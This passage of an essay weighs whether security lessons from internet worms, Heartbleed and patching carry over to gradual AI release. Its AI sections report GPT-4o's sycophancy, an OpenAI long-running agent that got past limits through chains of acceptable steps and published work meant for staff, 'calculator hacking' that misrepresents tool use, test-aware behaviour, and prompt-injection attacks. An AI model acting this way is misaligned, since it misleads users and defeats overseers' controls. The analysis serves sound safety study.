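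The decline in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking for flaws. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how many people were looking or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in two other projects, Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell with the number of fixes. That doesn't show which caused the other, but it is a reason to be careful with raw counts.

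The method could also exaggerate or understate progress. When an outside supplier fixed several flaws in one update, Ozment and Schechter sometimes had to count them as one, which may have made the decline look steeper. But they also couldn't account for changes that made flaws less harmful without removing them. For example, OpenBSD had begun placing data at unpredictable locations in memory, which makes some flaws much harder to exploit.

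Ozment and Schechter deliberately chose to study OpenBSD, an unusually careful project. If its security had not improved, less careful projects probably wouldn't have improved either, but its success doesn't show that ordinary software improves in the same way. *Is finding security holes a good idea* (Rescorla, 2004) had found no convincing decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered in three of the four operating systems it studied, though its data did not reliably show when each flaw was introduced.

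Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. They found that both became more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Both kinds of learning improve security, but there is much stronger evidence that developers repair old mistakes than that they learn to avoid new ones. This difference matters for a product that its maker replaces every year instead of maintaining.

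None of these studies isolates the effect of attacks. They count reported or repaired flaws, whether or not anyone exploited them, so they show what continued scrutiny after release can achieve. Much of that scrutiny came from people trying to find flaws before attackers did.

### Six conditions for learning

The cases suggest that people can learn from an attack, and use the lesson in time, if six conditions hold:

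1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Someone finds its cause.
3. A fix exists, or someone can make one.
4. The fix reaches those who are exposed.
5. It arrives before the next attack.
6. The damage is survivable.

All six have to hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53% of the time.

The internet's engineers were lucky that the worms were so easy to notice. The Morris worm usually checked whether a machine already had a copy of it, but one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running. The copies piled up and slowed machines so much that their owners noticed. Experts told GAO that a slightly different worm could have stayed hidden for weeks while it changed people's files. Slammer was also conspicuous because it never stopped sending copies of itself. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped sending after ten minutes, identifying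 the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and some of the infected machines might never have been found.

Finding the cause was also relatively easy. Teams at Berkeley and MIT captured copies of the Morris worm and translated them back into readable code by the morning of 4 November. They could read the source code of the programs the worm attacked and test whether a change kept it out. Administrators who patched only Sendmail discovered that a partial diagnosis was still misleading.

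In most of these cases, a fix already existed or took a few days or months to make. Getting it to the machines that needed it was usually harder. A fix that protects people without any action from them, such as a firewall that is on by default, avoids much of this problem. People had to switch to SSH themselves, but they wanted to use it.

How long defenders have to respond depends on how fast an attack spreads. In 1988 a patch that arrived on the second day still helped, because the Morris worm spread slowly enough for people to fight it. Slammer infected almost all of its victims before anyone could respond, so only work done before 25 January 2003 could have protected them. Against faster attacks, defenders have to rely more on preparation than repair, and they have to learn what to fix from an earlier failure or from someone who found the flaw before it was exploited.

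The Morris worm did limited damage partly because the internet's computers varied. The worm could run on only two makes of computer, and it reached at most about a tenth of the internet. A Harvard researcher estimated the total loss at between $100,000 and $10 million, mostly in staff and computer time. The damage was also limited because Morris gave the worm no instructions to destroy anything, though Spafford thought a programmer of Morris's ability could easily have added some.

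## What attacks did not teach the internet

Critics of learning from exploitation cite the same history, in which repairs were slow, many machines never got them, and some problems kept coming back. Some of their best evidence is about installing patches, the last step of a repair.

### How administrators patched OpenSSL

On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt connections, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a server, and released patches the same day. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) repeatedly tested 891 servers to see how their administrators responded. He sent each server a message one byte too long. Only unpatched servers accepted the message, which did not harm them.

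These administrators should have been better than average at patching, since they had chosen to run security software and the news was hard to miss. But after two weeks they had fixed less than a third of the servers. By day 27, 60% were still vulnerable and patching had almost stopped.

On 13 September a worm called Slapper appeared, which broke into servers through the flaw, and a second wave of patching began. The trend suggested that about a third of the servers would remain vulnerable even after that. Rescorla concluded that people fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act when they hear of a flaw, those who act when someone exploits it, and those who don't act at all. The second group did learn from exploitation, but only once the worm was spreading.

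It can be reasonable to wait before installing a security patch. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, point out that a new patch may have bugs of its own, though an administrator who waits too long risks a break-in. OpenSSL's first corrected version had a new fault that let attackers crash a server. The second was hard to install, and the third came out ten days after the original announcement. Most people who had installed the first version didn't upgrade again. In open-source software generally, about 7% of security fixes fail to remove the flaw completely, and nearly 5% damage the program in some way.

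Caution doesn't explain everything, however. Administrators could have blocked the attack without a patch by turning off an obsolete protocol in their settings. At most ten of the servers seem to have had this protection at any one time, probably because most vendors' notices didn't make clear that turning off the protocol would work.

Large hosting companies did better than people running a server or two. At day 27, 71% of the smallest operators' servers were vulnerable, compared with 15% at Verio, the largest hosting company in the sample. A fix spreads much faster if one competent organisation can install it for everyone.

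### The share still exposed

A simple formula describes this kind of patching. If f is the share of machines that nobody ever patches, and h is the number of days it takes to patch half of the others, the share still exposed after t days is:

U(t) = f + (1 − f) · 2^(−t/h)

Suppose h is 30 days and f is 5%. Then 90% of machines are exposed on day 5, 53% on day 30 and 17% on day 90. If attackers need five days to turn a published flaw into a working exploit, 90% of machines are still exposed when the exploit is ready.

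Faster patching helps much more against late attacks than against early ones. If owners patch twice as quickly, so that h is 15, exposure on day 90 falls from 17% to about 6%, but on day 5 it only falls from 90% to 80%. Protecting half of the machines by day 5 would require an h of less than five days. Exposure also never drops below f, however fast the other owners patch, so an attacker who waits can always find a vulnerable machine.

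Rescorla fitted a curve of the same form to the first four weeks of his data. In terms of this formula, h was only about six days but f was about 60%. The people who were going to patch did so quickly, and most people did nothing. But f isn't really a constant, because some of them patched later because of the worm.

### Heartbleed

In 2014 researchers found a worse flaw in OpenSSL, known as Heartbleed. A computer could check that an encrypted connection was still working by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request included the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a single word, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory. This could include customers' passwords or the server's private key, the secret it uses to prove its identity. The faulty code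 had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed. The range is wide because many sites had patched before the count began. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within a day of the announcement on 7 April, and all of the top 500 within two days, but by then 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching slowed sharply after two weeks. Almost two months after the announcement, 3% were still vulnerable, or between one in 18 and one in eight of the sites originally exposed.

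This was a much better response than in 2002, but attackers were also quick. Durumeric and colleagues examined recorded traffic from four networks and found no sign that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before it was announced. The first attempts came less than 24 hours after the announcement.

A patch stopped further leaks but did not protect a site whose key an attacker had already stolen. To be safe, the site also had to create a new key, get a new certificate (a signed file that confirms the key belongs to the site), and then revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop accepting it. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, though 73% of the vulnerable servers received the patch in that time. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14% kept the same key, which made the replacement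 useless.

*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that after three weeks administrators had left more than 87% of the vulnerable certificates unrevoked. It calculated that a fifth of those certificates would remain valid for two years or more if never revoked, and a thief with the key could impersonate the site all that time. According to Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates*, only 14% of affected sites had changed the key, replaced the certificate and revoked the old one.

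Some of this neglect had practical causes. Browsers check lists of revoked certificates, and one authority's list grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes after one large customer, CloudFlare, revoked its certificates. CloudFlare estimated the cost of the extra traffic at about $400,000 a month. Dumitraș (2014), who worked on the certificate study, added that revocation didn't always work, because an attacker could stop a browser from reaching the list, and many browsers would then accept the certificate anyway. But he also thought many administrators hadn't understood why they needed to revoke the old certificate.

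Ignorance seems to have been part of the problem with patching as well. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began notifying the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in two waves to compare the groups. Notified operators were 47% more likely to patch than those not yet contacted. So at least some of the operators who looked as if they would never patch only needed to be told that their servers were vulnerable.

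Heartbleed did teach the industry that OpenSSL needed more money. Much of the web's commerce depended on the library, yet it had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Anyone could have seen beforehand that this was too little, but the large technology companies that relied on OpenSSL began to pay for its upkeep only after the near-disaster of Heartbleed. By the end of 2016 its developers were making three times as many changes a month as before and had found and fixed 91 more vulnerabilities.

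### Whether finding flaws uses them up

If many people patch late or never, publishing a flaw may do more harm than good. Rescorla examined this possibility in his later study of whether finding security holes is a good idea.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it and the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw too and break into the machines that people haven't patched. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If she stays silent, there is no cost unless a criminal finds the flaw as well, which has some probability p. In that case the criminal exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before others notice and the public attacks begin. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only if:

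p · (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if the secret attacks would add 25% to the damage, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if the chance that a criminal will find it is above 80%. That chance depends on how many flaws the program has. If there are only a few and people are steadily finding and fixing them, someone else will probably find this one soon. If there are so many that researchers find only a small fraction, the chance is tiny and not reporting the flaw is safer.

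Rescorla found very little evidence that researchers were running out of flaws to find. Even when he ignored the biases in his data that exaggerated how quickly flaws were being used up, his model implied that half of them would still be undiscovered after nearly three years. He suggested putting less effort into finding ordinary flaws and more into faster patching and recovery from attacks.

Heartbleed is some evidence against the idea that two people rarely find the same flaw. It went unreported for two years, and then a Google engineer and a Finnish security company discovered it independently within two weeks of each other. One example can't establish the value of p, but it suggests that researchers don't search at random. They follow the same trends and use the same tools, so when one of them finds a flaw, others may be able to find it too.

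Ariel Waissbein of Core Security raised a different objection with Rescorla on a mailing list in 2004. He thought the real benefit came when security researchers learned from mistakes, built a theory about them and conclusively solved a whole class of problem. Rescorla's paper partly allows for this, because it leaves out research into new kinds of flaw and new defences. Waissbein's objection is a fair criticism of any attempt to judge the value of finding flaws by counting them, though a solution only helps if someone applies it.

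Automatic updates have also weakened the argument since 2004. Rescorla himself expected this, because faster patching reduces C_pub, the cost of publishing a flaw.

The OpenBSD study seems to contradict Rescorla. This may be partly because he took his dates from a public database, while Ozment and Schechter took theirs from the source code. But Rescorla argued that errors in his database would usually make flaws look newer than they were, which should have created a false decline rather than hidden a real one. Bad dates are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

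The number of years studied probably matters too. In OpenBSD the decline became statistically significant only towards the end of the sixth year. Rescorla had about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, probably too little to detect such a slow improvement. He had nearly seven years for his other two operating systems, Windows NT and Solaris, but their makers, unlike OpenBSD's developers, had not made security a priority. More people may also have searched for flaws in Windows as it became more popular, which would hide any decline in the number left to find.

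The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, but he didn't show that the rate was constant. The trend was downward in three of his four systems, though too uncertain to rely on. Both studies suggest that progress is slow at best, and a critic can add that most products change too soon to benefit from it.

### Routing, which nobody owns

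Some weaknesses lasted for decades because no single organisation could fix them. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately managed networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989, to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. The original protocol has no way to check these claims, so a network can announce someone else's addresses and receive the traffic meant for them.

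In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom complied by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses, meant only for use inside the country. A provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. In 2018 thieves deliberately used false routes to divert traffic meant for Amazon's address-lookup service, and stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

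Engineers understood the cause and had a partial remedy ready by 2012. The holder of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. Such records did not cover more than half of the internet's routes until 2024. They also identify only the network where a route should end, so an attacker can still claim to be one step away from the rightful owner. A standard from 2017 would let networks verify every step, but hardly any do, because it offers little protection until most of the other networks along the route adopt it too.

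The main obstacle is that a network bears the cost of checking its neighbours' announcements, while much of the benefit goes to other networks. Each accident reminds people of the problem but doesn't give any single network enough reason to solve it.

### Cameras with factory passwords

In 2016 three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that searched the internet for cheap connected devices such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. It tried to log in to them with about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. This gave Mirai control of some 600,000 devices at its peak. On 21 October attackers used devices infected with Mirai to flood the servers of Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. The attack made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of the day.

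The danger of weak passwords had been known since at least 1988, when the Morris worm guessed them, but the makers of a $30 camera had little reason to protect against it. Many of the devices had no practical way to get updates, and some had passwords that the owner couldn't change. Owners had no reason to complain, because an infected camera usually kept working. The attack hurt Dyn and its customers, who had not bought the cameras and could not fix them.

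Mirai's creators soon published its source code, and other criminals used it to build their own versions. In this case, legislators probably did more than the market to make manufacturers change. Since 2020, California has required new connected devices to come with a unique password or make the user set a new one, and Britain banned easily guessed factory passwords in 2024.

### Memory errors

Code Red, Slammer, Blaster, Slapper, Heartbleed and the Morris worm's attack on fingerd all involved memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data beyond the space set aside for it. Programmers wrote most of this software in C and C++, which allow such mistakes. Other languages check each access as the program runs, or won't compile a program that might make certain errors.

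For decades, software makers usually responded by finding these errors one at a time, training programmers to avoid them and adding defences that made them harder to exploit. These measures helped, but in 2019 memory errors still accounted for 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android. Google then began to write more of Android's new code in safer languages, especially Rust, and left most of the old code alone. It reported that the share had fallen to 24% by 2024, and in November 2025 it reported that the share was below 20%. The annual number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share didn't fall only because more flaws of other kinds were reported.

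This worked quickly even though much old C and C++ code remained. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people have already found many of those in older code. It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Google needed both repair after release, which made the old code safer, as it did in OpenBSD, and the change of language, which stopped programmers from adding the same mistakes to new code.

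Google also estimates that Android's Rust code has about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The size of that gap is uncertain because the Rust figure rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, and people have had less time to examine the newer code. Such densities also depend heavily on what people count. Ozment and Schechter found about seven reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines in OpenBSD, which is mostly written in C. But the fall in Android's annual numbers doesn't depend on this comparison, and it is strong evidence that a change in design can reduce memory vulnerabilities where years of patching did not.

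Safer languages were available long before 2019. Java came out in 1995 but was too slow for some of the work done in C. Rust reached its first stable version in 2015. Even with a suitable language, somebody has to pay to retrain programmers and connect the new code to the old.

### Who paid for insecure software

In 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, argued that much insecurity came from bad incentives rather than bad engineering. People tend to buy the software that others already use, so a company that gets to market first may dominate it for years. A competitor that spends an extra year on security may have no customers left to win. Buyers also can't easily tell a secure program from an insecure one, so they won't pay more for a vendor's promise of security.

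Software licences strengthened these incentives. A typical licence supplied the program "as is" and either excluded the vendor's liability for damage or limited it to the price of the product. American courts have generally upheld such terms. A company whose server went down because of a flaw therefore usually covered its own losses, and a third party attacked from that server had even less chance of compensation.

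Vendors still had reputations to protect, and Microsoft's reforms after Code Red and Nimda suggest that reputation can matter a great deal to a company with large business customers. Damage to reputation is less of a threat to a camera maker with a little-known brand. A few years after those worms, Rescorla knew of no good evidence that public embarrassment made vendors produce safer software, and had heard of some vendors who were unmoved by it.

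Liability has drawbacks too. OpenSSL's handful of developers could not have paid for the damage from Heartbleed, and they might have stopped giving the library away if the law had made them responsible. Small companies might also have avoided making useful products that carried some risk. The European Union tried to deal with this in a 2024 directive that treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation if a defect injures them or destroys their data. The rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, nearly four decades after the Morris worm. They exempt free software that people develop outside a business.

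### Penetrate and patch

Security specialists have complained since the 1970s about a practice they call "penetrate and patch". Testers or attackers break into a system, its maker repairs the hole they used, and the cycle starts again. A patch may introduce a new flaw, and one group's failure to break in doesn't prove that a more skilled group would fail too. The defender has to find every hole because an attacker needs only one. The critics wanted designers to decide at the start what a system must never allow, and then build it so that they could check that it met this requirement.

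Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the first firewalls, included "penetrate and patch" in a 2005 list of the dumbest ideas in computer security. If the approach worked, he argued, Internet Explorer would have run out of flaws by then. Rescorla had counted 39 published vulnerabilities in a single version of that browser in 2002. Ranum was right that patching had not made the browser safe, but his test was a little unfair because Microsoft kept adding code that contained new flaws.

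The usual reply is that the internet's designers couldn't have known which threats would matter. David Clark, one of its chief architects, listed the project's original goals in a 1988 paper. These were above all to connect existing networks, and to keep communication going if some of them failed. They did not include protection against hostile users. Clark has since said that the designers knew untrustworthy people existed but thought they could keep them out. Nobody was planning for online banking or for cameras in millions of homes. Strong encryption was slow on the computers of the time, and governments restricted it. If the designers had insisted on solving every security problem first, people might have adopted a simpler and less secure network instead.

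Something like this happened to Multics, an operating system begun in the 1960s with security as a central aim. It was written mostly in a language that tracked the length of each piece of text, so buffer overflows were rare. But it was expensive, and Unix, which was simpler and ran on cheaper machines, spread much further.

Multics also shows the limits of the reply, because its designers had largely avoided buffer overflows 20 years before the Morris worm exploited one. A study for the US Air Force described this general type of attack in 1972. BGP's designers could not have been expected to foresee how criminals would use it in 2018, because they had planned it for a much smaller network whose operators mostly knew each other. But the companies that sold cameras with factory passwords in 2016 could have learned from decades of other people's experience, and they lost almost nothing by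 ignoring it.

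## Does release reveal failures that can then be fixed?

Supporters and critics of gradual release disagree first about how much developers learn from it. The method works if real use exposes a failure that tests missed and the repair then lasts. Internet engineers often found such failures and made lasting repairs, though slowly. The record for AI is much shorter, and the most detailed accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in making gradual release look good.

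### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by the next day all users had it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

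OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and included newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

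The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with everyone else's.

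The employees who try out each model by hand were less sure. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company relied on the good numbers rather than its testers' impressions.

OpenAI watched the results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

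OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said faults such as deception or unreliability could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers before some launches, and promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected people to notice little difference. The software developer Simon Willison had found its first statement lacking in detail, but he compared the longer one to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down (Willison, 2025).

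This is a fairly good case for learning from release, since the public exposed in days a fault that the tests had missed. But OpenAI was already learning from real users. Their reactions in the A/B test had helped persuade it to go ahead, and the new training signal also came from users. Part of what OpenAI learned from them was to flatter people. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A developer with millions of users can still collect the wrong evidence this way, because someone who clicks a thumb is judging one answer, while someone who complains in public has probably thought about how the model behaves over a whole conversation.

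OpenAI also probably did not need the public to find this fault. Its own testers had noticed something before the launch, and their doubts could have been enough to stop the launch under the rules OpenAI adopted afterwards.

OpenAI removed the update, but that did not fix the underlying model. Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, had died about two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with earlier versions of GPT-4o. Whatever the court decides about his case, going back to an older version could not show that it was safe for someone like him.

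### The long-running model

OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model, described earlier, is a better example of a deliberate trial. When the model misbehaved, OpenAI had to pause its staff's access and write new tests, according to its July 2026 account.

The old tests had missed this behaviour because OpenAI designed them for models that worked for shorter periods. Those models usually stopped and reported back when they met an obstacle. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way past a limit that OpenAI had set. The company's controls also checked each action separately, so the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

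This time OpenAI did find part of the cause. It says its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It also found that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. That would mean the fix worked beyond the examples that prompted it, but OpenAI gives no figures. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. Several weeks is a short time, though, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month.

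OpenAI says the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode is much better evidence for restricted trials than for public release, because the users were OpenAI's own staff, who could report faults directly, and the company could pause the model without cutting off any customers. A restricted trial is the first step of iterative deployment, but its success doesn't show that the public should take part in the next step.

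The trial also didn't keep every effect inside the company. In one internal test, the model published work it had been told to share only with staff. OpenAI took the work down quickly, but outsiders had already copied the method. The method was a harmless improvement to a public programming contest, but if it had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

Small trials also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, and conversations are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in n of them is:

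1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a fault has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in any given conversation. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of producing it at least once, and it takes about 300,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95%. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had only one conversation a week, they would produce that many in about six minutes, though somebody would still have to recognise the fault and report it.

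A company's staff also differ from its customers. Few employees will ask a model for help with a fraud or confide in it every night for months. A restricted trial is therefore a good way to discover what an agent does when a task is difficult, but it reveals little about what happens to a vulnerable person. The case for learning from public use is strongest for harms to vulnerable people, but so is the objection that the public never agreed to be test subjects.

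### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI announced a method that might reveal, before a model is released, some of what developers would learn from releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with a model already in service and remove details that identify the user. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a second AI model counts the known kinds. The forecast rate for each kind is roughly the share of replies that show it. After the release, the researchers count again in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

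They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 54%.

The 92% comes from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the existing test got seven. Each was a kind of forbidden content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. When Williams and colleagues also included misaligned actions, such as deceiving users about tools, the simulation got 84% of changes that large right. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't tell which of its forecasts are this reliable. Across all 27 comparable cases of forbidden content,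 including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the existing test 16 times (59%).

Simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common with GPT-5.4 as it had been with GPT-5.2 also worked well. The simulation's predictions were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. The simulation did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. It was closer in eight of those 11 categories.

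The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but a few were much worse. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think most of their large errors arose because the simulation ran the model somewhat differently from the real service, a difference that engineers could correct.

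The simulation also underestimated how often the new model would encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot, an error that matters more after the GPT-4o episode. It predicted 10.6 such replies per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. This may be partly because the method tests a single reply in a conversation that the older model had shaped, whereas reliance probably builds up over many replies. In early experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

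The team deserves credit for publishing these results. It registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance, although it revised them after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes.

Simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 which conversations were tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones. A model that tries to behave well only during tests would therefore find it harder to tell when to do so.

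But the method can't reliably catch rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities. And because the graders read the model's written reasoning, the audit may miss deception if that reasoning stops reflecting the intentions of future models.

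Agents pose a further problem because they change things outside the conversation. If the researchers let an unreleased agent send real emails or delete real files, the test could cause the harm it was supposed to predict, so they had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough background material, such as a copy of the relevant code and records of past tool use, a detector asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This experiment used 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. It probably wouldn't have predicted everything the long-running model did, since earlier models had given up on tasks that the new one kept working on.

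Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses a similar arrangement for its AI customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that simulated conversations revealed a faulty configuration and several tool-use failures before customers encountered them. The bank's engineers replaced any tool that changes a customer's records with a stand-in, so the simulation did not test those changes. They still rely on live results to decide what to deploy.

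OpenAI describes simulation as "a complement to, not a replacement for" tests in which people try to make a model fail. Simulation doesn't fully replace release either, because it relies on conversations people had with an earlier model. But once a company has a model in use, it can find many of the next one's common faults without exposing anyone to them. This weakens the argument that developers must release each new model to the public to learn from it.

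Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### Why models are harder to repair than programs

A programmer fixing a vulnerability can usually find the faulty code, change it and check that the attack no longer works, though security fixes in open-source software have sometimes failed. By contrast, OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists several changes that may have contributed to the problem but identifies no single cause. Part of the problem seems to have come from how the changes combined, which nobody can find by inspecting each change separately.

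A developer who doesn't know what causes a failure often has to train the model on examples of it and hope that the model learns the general lesson, but it may learn only the examples. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. Researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. The copy trained on the first tool's 7,132 attacks did worse against new attacks than the copy trained on the second tool's 4,282. In the worst case, the first copy followed the attacker's instructions in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the second.

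The researchers attribute the difference to the first tool repeatedly finding the same few tricks in new words. The difference could be partly chance, since they tested only 40 tasks, chosen for being easy to attack. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. A developer that counts the attacks it has trained against may therefore overestimate how much it has fixed.

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Zorz notes that agents hardened by standard methods may learn to quit whenever something looks suspicious, which stops the attack but also leaves the user's task undone. The rates that Williams and colleagues measured in real ChatGPT conversations show how unevenly behaviour changes from one model to the next. These are five of the nine kinds of forbidden content in their comparison, in cases per 100,000 replies:

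| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

Help with non-violent wrongdoing fell with every release, as supporters of iterative deployment would hope. But hateful content more than tripled, then halved, then doubled, which shows that an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was still present in GPT-5.4. All the rates in the table are low, and they often varied more during one model's time in service than between models. Users' requests and OpenAI's system prompts also changed, so the table can't show that fixing one failure made another more common.

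OpenBSD became safer over the years largely because its developers kept most of the old code, so their fixes stayed in place. A company that retrains or replaces its model has to retest every earlier fix.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Software engineers eventually learned to prevent SQL injection, an attack that looks very similar to prompt injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by inserting the text from its search box, a visitor who types part of a command instead of a search term may get the database to run it, and so read or change everything stored there.

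The remedy for SQL injection is to send the database the command and the visitor's text separately, in a parameterised query. The database then can't treat the text as a command, whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, that it peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of break-ins before safer defaults became common. He says the attack is now rare on websites. Developers learned from exploitation slowly, as they usually do, but in this case they ended up with a proper solution.

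In the article, from December 2025, he warns that prompt injection may never have such a solution. His example is a recruiter who asks an AI system to assess a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model receives the request and the CV as one stretch of text and only predicts what should come next. Nothing inside it separates commands from data in the way a database can. Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, or by marking where the CV begins and ends, but neither method enforces a boundary between the two.

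He recommends assuming that attackers will sometimes succeed, and limiting what the system can do when that happens. While an assistant reads email from strangers, for instance, it should have no more power than its owner would give those strangers. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may be a bad use for a language model. Prompt injection doesn't meet the third of the six conditions for learning from an attack, because there isn't yet a complete fix to install.

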